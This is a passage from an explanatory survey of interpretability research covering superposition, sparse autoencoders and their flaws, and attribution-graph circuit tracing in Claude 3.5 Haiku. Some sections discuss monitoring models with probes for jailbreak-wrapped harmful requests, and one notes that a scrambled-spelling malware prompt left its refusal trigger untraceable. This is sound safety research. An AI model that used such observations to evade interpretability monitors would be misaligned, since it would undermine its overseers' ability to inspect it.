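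*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to derive a limit on how many such pairs a network can compute. Suppose that a network must be able, with suitable weights, to compute any ordered list of M pairs. Even a fixed set of M pairs has M! orderings, so the weights must hold about M log M bits. A few layers of n neurons have on the order of n² weights, and if each holds a fixed number of bits, M can be at most about n²/log n. Storing M features takes only about log M dimensions, so the gap between storing and computing is exponential. The bound applies to a network that could compute any such list, and one particular function may need far fewer neurons. The result is mildly good news for interpretability because it suggests that the number of features a network computes is limited by the number of its weights.

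None of these constructions shows that training finds such solutions, and one apparent example turned out to be misleading. As Shi and colleagues recount, Braun and others trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it did better than a network that handled 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and others then found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing, the network handled only half of the features. When they changed the loss from squared error to the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more, it learned to handle all 100, spreading each over five to seven neurons.

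### Evidence against the assumptions

The toy model assumes that features are sparse. This is plausible for most of them, since few tokens refer to any given person, but nobody can measure sparsity directly without already knowing the features. A feature's frequency also affects how the features are arranged. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of the pentagon more frequent, the other directions moved away from it.

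The basic version also assumes that features occur independently, but in real data they do not. Fur, ears and eyes, for example, tend to appear together. In further experiments, the toy networks put features that occur together at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was not. With still less room, they merged two such features into one and lost the distinction between them. Features that never occur together ended up pointing in opposite directions. Correlation can therefore help an analyst, because the features active on a narrow set of inputs may hardly overlap. But Elhage and colleagues warn that safety claims need explanations that hold on all inputs.

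The assumption that each feature has a single direction has attracted the most criticism. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that GPT-2 and another language model, Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week in a circle in calendar order, and do the same with the months. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A feature combining latitude and longitude would fail this test because the two can vary independently. They propose a revised superposition hypothesis in which activations are sums of many small irreducible features, some with more than one dimension.

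Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They then moved the model's activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation at that token with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token. GPT-2 got only 8 of the 49 right despite having the circle, so having the circle does not show that a model can calculate with it. The researchers also found few other interpretable features of this kind and could not tell whether such features were rare or their search had missed them.

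They had suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, because "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the days behave more like seven separate states. When they moved an early activation in Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the ring, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as clock times did. Moving a day along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train, while moving it in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one or two hours.

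The representations of the seven days still lie in one plane, so a list of unrelated directions would miss their order. But a smooth curve drawn through them includes points the model may never use. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) treats this as an additional problem for the analyst, who has to find both the subspace a concept occupies and its shape within that subspace.

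## 2023 to 2025: sparse autoencoders and their shortcomings

If a network stores features in overlapping directions, an analyst who can see only its activations has to work out both the directions and which of them are active. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers mostly attempted this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to a single feature.

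*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) did much to popularise the method. The team, at Anthropic, had first tried to train language models without superposition by allowing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons still had several meanings. A simple example shows why. A network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations that each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires in only one of them, the network predicts perfectly there and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in two, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, so the team turned to dictionary learning.

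### The method step by step

The first step is to collect activations. Bricken and colleagues ran a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on a large body of text and recorded about 8 billion activation vectors, each a list x of 512 numbers. The SAE's encoder turns each vector into a longer list f, with one number for every dictionary entry (4,096 in the run they studied most):

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

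The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Column i of W_d is the direction of entry i, and fᵢ is how strongly that entry is active. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total activity, so training keeps most entries at zero on any given input. Without it, infinitely many combinations of the 4,096 entries could produce the same 512 numbers. The columns of W_d must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making f small and the columns long.

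Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak encoder because they worried that the full search used in compressed sensing might recover features that the network itself could not access.

Next, researchers label the entries by looking at the text on which each one fires. Because there are thousands of entries, they usually have a language model write an explanation of each from some examples. To score the explanation, a model given only that explanation predicts how strongly the entry will fire on new text. One of the 4,096 entries responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active. The share was 98% when the entry was strongly active and 25% when it was barely active. No single neuron responded in the same way, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

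The last step is to test the label by steering. The SAE is trained without the network's output, so an entry's effect on that output is independent evidence. The researchers held the Arabic entry at its maximum while the network continued a list of numbers, and the network generated text that fitted the label.

Bricken and colleagues also had a team member, Adam Jermyn, rate dictionary entries and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median dictionary entry scored 12, and he considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

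### Shrinkage and the newer designs

The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate how active each feature is. Suppose that a feature has a true activation of 1 and the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. The SAE then chooses f to minimise

(1 − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE gives the feature an activation of 0.5, although a value of 1 would reconstruct the original activation perfectly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to illustrate the bias, which researchers call shrinkage. By the same calculation, the SAE sets a feature to zero if its true activation is below λ/2. Scaling the activations back up does not fully correct the problem, because the penalty also distorts the directions that the SAE learns.

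Rajamanoharan and colleagues split the encoder into two parts. In their gated SAE, one part determines which entries are active, the other estimates how active they are, and the penalty applies only to the first. On language models of up to 7 billion weights, the gated SAE needed about half as many active entries as a standard SAE for a comparable reconstruction.

At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty altogether. Their TopK design keeps the k largest numbers in the encoder's output and sets the rest to zero:

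f = TopK(W_e(x − b))

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

To check for shrinkage, they kept the choice of active entries fixed and searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. These values tended to be higher than the encoder's in SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs. One drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly k active entries, however simple or complicated it is. A later variant, BatchTopK, lets the number differ between tokens.

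*Gemma Scope* (2024) is an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. These SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each entry its own threshold θ, sets values below θ to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The penalty counts active entries instead of adding up their activity, so a strongly active entry is penalised no more than a weakly active one. The count does not change smoothly, so training has to use approximate gradients.

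These designs reconstruct activations better for a given number of active entries, but TopK and JumpReLU both produce some entries that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and often have no clear meaning. A penalty on the average number of active entries does not prevent this, since a dictionary with a few entries that fire very often and many that fire rarely can have the same average as one whose entries all fire moderately often.

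### From one layer to GPT-4

In 2023 it was unclear whether the method would work on anything larger than a toy model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Gao and colleagues applied it to GPT-4 a few weeks later. In the table, dead entries are those that never fired on a large sample of text.

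| Network | Dictionary entries | Dead entries | Quality of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 4,096 | 4% | 79% of the benefit of the feed-forward layer kept |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | At least 65% of variance explained |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | At least 65% of variance explained |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | At least 65% of variance explained |
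| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | Loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute |

Many of the entries from Claude 3 Sonnet were abstract. One fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another entry fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code, including divisions by zero and misspelled variables, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers forced this entry on, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they forced it to a large negative value, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

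Templeton and colleagues also found entries for deception, sycophancy and biological weapons. They warned against concluding much from these entries, because a model can represent the concept of lying without producing lies.

The dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them, even in a dictionary of 34 million entries. Whether a concept had an entry depended mostly on how often it came up. As a rule of thumb, a dictionary needs about a billion live entries to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, and the largest one had only 12 million. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had taken.

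The labels also made the entries look simpler than they were. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" entry has nothing to do with the bridge, because the label describes only the strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues had themselves reported that weak activations included other landmarks. They defended their approach by arguing that strong activations have the most influence on what the model does. That is reasonable for steering, but less so for an alarm, where weak activations also have to be interpreted. Automated scores can hide the same problem. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a unit fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "fires on the word stop" still gets a high score.

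### What the reconstruction leaves out

To measure what an SAE misses, researchers usually replace the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. They then compare this with how much worse it predicts when the activations are set to zero. Bricken and colleagues' 79% means the reconstruction worsened predictions 21% as much as zeroing the layer's neurons did. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 entries, reached 94.5%.

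Gao and colleagues showed that this measure can greatly overstate a dictionary's quality in a large model. Their GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%, but zeroing GPT-4's residual stream damages its predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They therefore estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does when the reconstruction replaces its activations at a single layer. It was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

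A larger dictionary would help, but apparently only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, and the fit was much better when the formula included a term that does not shrink as the dictionary grows. With 32 entries active at a time, the formula implies that about 30% of the variance is unexplained with 16 million entries and about 20% with an unlimited number, though the second figure is a long extrapolation. The researchers suggest that some of the remaining error may be unstructured noise, in which case losing it might not matter much, or other kinds of structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture.

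### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same network and found that entries split as the dictionary grew. With 512 entries, one fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 entries, three did. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 that contained ordinary text, a pattern the researchers recognised only after decoding the strings. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven.

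This can be useful. The team had not expected a small network to distinguish between kinds of base64, and a small dictionary might serve as a summary of a large one. But it doesn't show which dictionary lists the network's real features. The training objective cannot determine this either, because an unlimited dictionary that explained nothing could still reach zero error with one active entry per input, by having a separate entry for every possible activation.

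In feature absorption, a general entry doesn't fire in some of the cases it should cover because a more specific entry fires instead. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) with the first letters of words. They used linear probes to find where Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, represents a word's first letter, and then looked for matching dictionary entries. One entry fired on words beginning with S, but not on "short". An entry specific to that word fired instead, and its direction included the information that the word begins with S.

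The sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to learn a "begins with S" entry that stays silent on some words beginning with S. Suppose that every word beginning with S adds a direction s to the activations, and that "short" also adds a direction t at right angles to s, both of length 1. An SAE with one entry for s and one for t needs both to represent "short", for a penalty of 2λ. If the second entry instead points along s + t, it can represent "short" alone, with an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.4λ. The encoder can keep the first entry silent on "short" by subtracting the component along t. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so training favours the second, which has the lower penalty. TopK also favours the second dictionary, because it uses one of the k places for "short" instead of two.

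Looking at the examples on which the S entry fires would not reveal the words it misses, because all of those examples do begin with S. An entry labelled "deception" could likewise miss a particular kind of deception that has its own entry. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, appears to reduce absorption substantially. It trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so the general entries have to work without the specific ones.

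### Different seeds and random networks

If SAEs find the features that a network really uses, two SAEs trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries had only about 30% of their entries in common. TopK SAEs were less consistent than the older ones with an L1 penalty, so the design that avoids shrinkage seems to make this problem worse.

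Bricken and colleagues had obtained a more encouraging result in 2023. They trained two copies of their one-layer transformer from different starting weights, then trained an SAE on each. They matched each entry in one dictionary with the most similar entry in the other, and the median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Many entries therefore recur, at least in a small network. But a list of a large model's features taken from one dictionary probably includes many that another training run would not have produced.

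A more basic check is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, trained TopK SAEs on the resulting networks, and had a language model explain 100 entries from each SAE. The language model then had to judge from each explanation whether the words marked in a text were the ones on which the entry had fired.

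In the larger models, the explanations for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Standard reconstruction measures were also similar in many cases. Only a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance. Heap and colleagues suggest that language itself is sparse, and that a random network may simply pass this structure on.

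In the random networks, however, the entries tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. An entry that always fires on the word "file" is easy to explain and so gets a high score, but it reveals nothing about what the network has learned. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They also found many single-token entries and could not make much sense of the rest.

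These results undermine the average interpretability score as evidence, but not the steering experiments, because a random network produces no sensible text to steer. The link between the code-bug entry and invented error messages must come from Claude 3 Sonnet's training. It is harder to say how many of the millions of other entries would pass a steering test.

### Detecting harmful intent

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers could not settle these arguments by checking a dictionary against them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with an added jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's refusals. They reasoned that if SAEs were as valuable as the effort going into them implied, they should do at least one practical job better than a simple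 method.

They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from the public dataset HarmBench and harmless ones from another, Alpaca. They used a further 1,014 examples of the same kind for validation. The main test used 3,850 examples chosen to differ from these. The test examples came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks, and some paired a harmful-looking request with a harmless instruction, such as to repeat the text in capital letters.

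The researchers compared two kinds of classifier, an ordinary linear probe on the model's activations and a probe that could use only a few SAE entries. They expected the SAE probe to do better on the unfamiliar examples. A linear probe can pick up any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless training examples, but a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts, such as danger or violence, should have fewer chances to do so.

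Instead, the linear probe did better, scoring a perfect 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE entry could not fit even the training data. With about 20 entries, the SAE probe did well on familiar examples but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half of that gap.

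Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations. On the unfamiliar examples, it scored 0.048 lower than the probe trained on the real activations, or 0.039 lower when the SAE had been trained further on chat. So some of what the SAE fails to reconstruct helps to identify harmful requests.

The failure has several possible explanations, and the experiment could not distinguish between them. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly. Or the dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, or may represent the accidental differences as clearly as the real ones. Smith and colleagues admitted they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should perform better.

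The team nevertheless decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being, as part of a wider change of strategy at Google DeepMind. This experiment alone would not have led them to do so. Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when using SAEs to steer models or make them forget dangerous knowledge, and the successes mostly came from narrow or artificial tasks. The team speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not consider them useless.

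The most extensive of the parallel studies was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with standard classifiers on many datasets. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of other methods did not consistently improve results. However, Smith and colleagues mention a team that used SAEs to detect misuse of biology and found that they did slightly better when it took each entry's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes able to combine information from the whole prompt could generally match this.

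### Discovering unknown concepts

A linear probe can find only a concept that someone has chosen in advance, and it needs labelled examples of that concept. An SAE needs neither, and its defenders argue that this matters more than its score on known concepts.

Templeton and colleagues, for example, asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. A transformer cannot do this while the word is still in its input, but the model replied that it had. The researchers noticed an entry for internal conflicts and dilemmas among those active just before the answer. When they raised it to twice its normal maximum, the model gave the word and replied that it could not really forget it. They say they might not have predicted that this concept would be involved. But an entry for openness and honesty had the same effect, and anyone studying deception would have tried that concept.

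They also built simple probes from the same few examples they had used to find the entries. They could not interpret the resulting directions, and in most cases steering with them failed where steering with the entries had worked. This suggests that the entries have an advantage when examples are scarce, but it is weak evidence about probes built from thousands of examples, such as the one in the Google DeepMind test.

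Another argument for dictionary learning comes from a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers had looked for features such as "black has a piece here" and concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly. It turned out to represent whether a square held the current player's piece or the opponent's. Templeton and colleagues point out that dictionary learning would not have started from a wrong assumption about which features to look for. But it may still miss features. When Robert Aizi trained SAEs on an Othello network in 2024, they found only 9 of the 180 board features he was looking for.

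The clearest practical success came from the Google DeepMind test itself. Smith and colleagues found that one of the entries that best separated the harmful from the harmless examples was for question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

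Even here, a simpler method may be enough. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by taking an ordinary linear probe and reading the texts that activated it most strongly. There is fairly good evidence that SAEs can reveal things nobody was looking for, but much less that they reveal things simpler methods would miss.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Research on the method has continued. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a design in which one entry can represent both a direction and its opposite. The standard design needs two entries for this because activations cannot be negative. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the researchers who did the 2025 comparison, says it is still reasonable to pursue more ambitious versions, as long as nobody confuses this with believing that the existing ones are already great.

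*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features, like the data in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore account for most of the activity even when most of its entries are wrong. Real language models may differ from the artificial data, but the result removes the main reason for treating a good reconstruction as a sign that the entries are correct.

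SAEs are still used mainly by interpretability researchers, and their best-supported uses are exploratory. Researchers look through the active entries when a model does something strange, or when they want to know how two sets of text differ. Comparing texts doesn't require an SAE for the model being studied, since an SAE for a small open model can reveal the same flaws in the data. For anyone who already knows what to detect and has labelled examples, a linear probe is normally the better first choice, because it takes less compute and is usually at least as accurate. SAEs also led to transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations, and which supplied the features for Dallas and Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

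## 2025: tracing how a language model computes an answer

A sparse autoencoder can show that features for Dallas and Texas are both active, but not whether one produced the other. Thousands of feed-forward neurons lie between the features of different layers. Each neuron responds nonlinearly to its input, so the effect of one feature on a later one depends on what else is active. In 2025, Anthropic addressed this problem in a commercial model by replacing the neurons with simpler units whose connections researchers could trace.

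### Transcoders

The simpler units come from a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate a feed-forward layer. Dunefsky and others proposed the method in 2024. It has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE's, but instead of rebuilding activations it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input h. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write the prediction as

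MLP(h) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

where z is the encoder's sparse list of feature activations. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, the direct effect of one feature on a later one at the same token is roughly the first feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction.

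Transcoders seem to gain this ability without losing much accuracy. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders and SAEs on the same parts of an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. With the same number of active features, the transcoders were about as accurate as the SAEs or slightly better in all six comparisons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ is

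ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) W_dec^(k→ℓ) a_k

where a_k lists the feature activations at layer k. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

The cross-layer design makes explanations shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it is less accurate if Claude does strengthen the Copenhagen signal layer by layer.

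### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model's feed-forward neurons with the transcoder's features. The resulting replacement model is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test was fairly hard because the researchers used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

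They then adapt the copy to a single prompt. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the original model's feed-forward output and the transcoder's prediction. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation factors (the numbers by which the model rescales its activations) at their values from the original run. These changes guarantee that the copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

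With attention and normalisation frozen, the features affect one another linearly. The influence of feature s on feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Routes through other features count as separate steps. A feature's input, before its threshold, is the sum of the influences on it. If a Texas feature received 4 from Dallas features, 1 from a feature for "state" and −0.5 from an error term, its input would be 4.5.

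An attribution graph is the diagram of these influences, and even a short prompt can produce millions of them. To decide what to keep, the researchers ignore the signs of the influences and scale them so that those entering each feature add up to 1. If N is the matrix of scaled influences, the total influence along paths of every length is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

They delete whatever has little total influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

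Next, people label the remaining features and group those that play the same role. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers treated the three features as one. They found no automatic method that grouped features well enough. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has since used language models for the labelling and grouping with useful results, but only on one model and a limited set of tasks. Its grouping also ignores how the features influence one another.

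The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by suppressing or activating groups of features in that model. The procedure clamps activations up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph and provide weaker evidence than they seem to. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

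### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when given the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Arithmetic is unusually convenient to study because researchers can plot how active a feature is on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, instead of guessing its meaning from examples.

The attribution graph has several parallel paths. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. In others, features for the approximate size of the two numbers activate features for a sum of about 92. The paths combine to give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

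The "6 + 9" feature is a necessary intermediate step. Suppose a feature receives an input p(a) from the first number and q(b) from the second, and fires when the total is positive. For any p and q,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

A feature for "the sum is 5" must fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both brackets on the left must be positive. Then at least one bracket on the right is positive, so the feature also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect a sum in one step. The model first needs narrower features for particular pairs, which it can then combine.

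Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activation of the features for a number ending in 6. The "6 + 9" feature and the features for sums ending in 5 weakened, while the path for approximate size hardly changed. The model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they reversed the approximate-size features instead, the last-digit path did not change. These results are good evidence for two largely separate paths. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 rather than 92, which would have the last digit of 6 + 6, so the explanation does not predict every detail.

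Lindsey and colleagues found that the same features are active in quite different texts that require an addition. Around the same time, Kantamneni and Tegmark found periodic representations of numbers in language models, consistent with the Clock algorithm that researchers had proposed for small networks. Ameisen and colleagues think their features are essentially high- and low-precision versions of that algorithm, although some, such as a feature for numbers starting with 95, do not fit this description.

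The researchers mislabelled some features even for arithmetic. They mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5 when they had only text examples, and discovered the error only from the full plots. No such plot exists for features related to refusal or deception.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published case studies are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When the method works, an experienced researcher can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, though testing takes longer. By comparison, analysing ten curve detectors by hand had taken months.

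Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in the adapted copy and in the original, the effects one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so short steps in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

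The most serious omission from attribution graphs is attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The graph shows that information about "Sally" came from earlier in the prompt, but not why the model attended to that position. Induction heads, which researchers understood years earlier, explain this better. They attend to "Sally" because it followed the previous "Aunt". Similarly, when Claude chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option.

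*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. An attention score depends on both a query and a key, so researchers have to consider pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of models, now offers a tool from the group OpenMOSS that includes attention in its graphs.

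Error terms can also hide the whole explanation, since nobody can interpret them or trace where they come from. In one test, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and Claude refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal. This failure matters because people trying to get round a model's safeguards often write strange prompts.

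A graph also shows only active features, although inactive ones can be just as important. Claude has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore leaves them out, so the researchers had to compare that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, to see why Claude answers.

Finally, each graph explains one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They could also calculate connections that do not depend on the prompt, but many of the strongest connections were between features that are never active together, so these connections have no effect. The connections were mostly interpretable only within a narrow subject such as addition. Lindsey and colleagues therefore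 warn that using these methods and finding no problem in a model is only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

### Replications and the rhyming poem

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for open models in May 2025. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, then published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a cross-layer transcoder to examine how GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another, which an earlier study had worked out by other means. The transcoder recovered interesting structure, but there were hints that transcoders divide up the computation differently. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to models that process images, but still relied on human experts to derive the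 final circuits.

The Anthropic result that other researchers have examined most closely is about poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They then suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at one token position at a time, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, activating a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. They found such features in only about half the poems they studied.

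Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in the open Qwen-3 models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both caused it to write that word and shaped the words before it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model must choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion model did this reliably, and removing its features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion weights often failed, but they improved when their own features for the planned word were multiplied by five. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom chose the earlier words of the line to lead to it.

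Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Interventions affected the rhyme only at or next to the last token before the rhyme word, and the line break had no special role. When Jacopin activated a rhyme word at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the word usually appeared at the start of the line and the rhyme stayed the same. Replacing the entire residual stream at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

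Jacopin does not consider this a refutation. The models were much smaller than Claude, and the features were found by searching decoder directions rather than from attribution graphs, which may have missed any that represent a plan. However, the last experiment did not depend on features, and it makes it unlikely that these small models plan rhymes at the line break. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to fully check the original result, because the model and its transcoder are private.

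### Counting characters along a curve

A list of separate features is sometimes a needlessly complicated explanation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, but it has to work out how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit.

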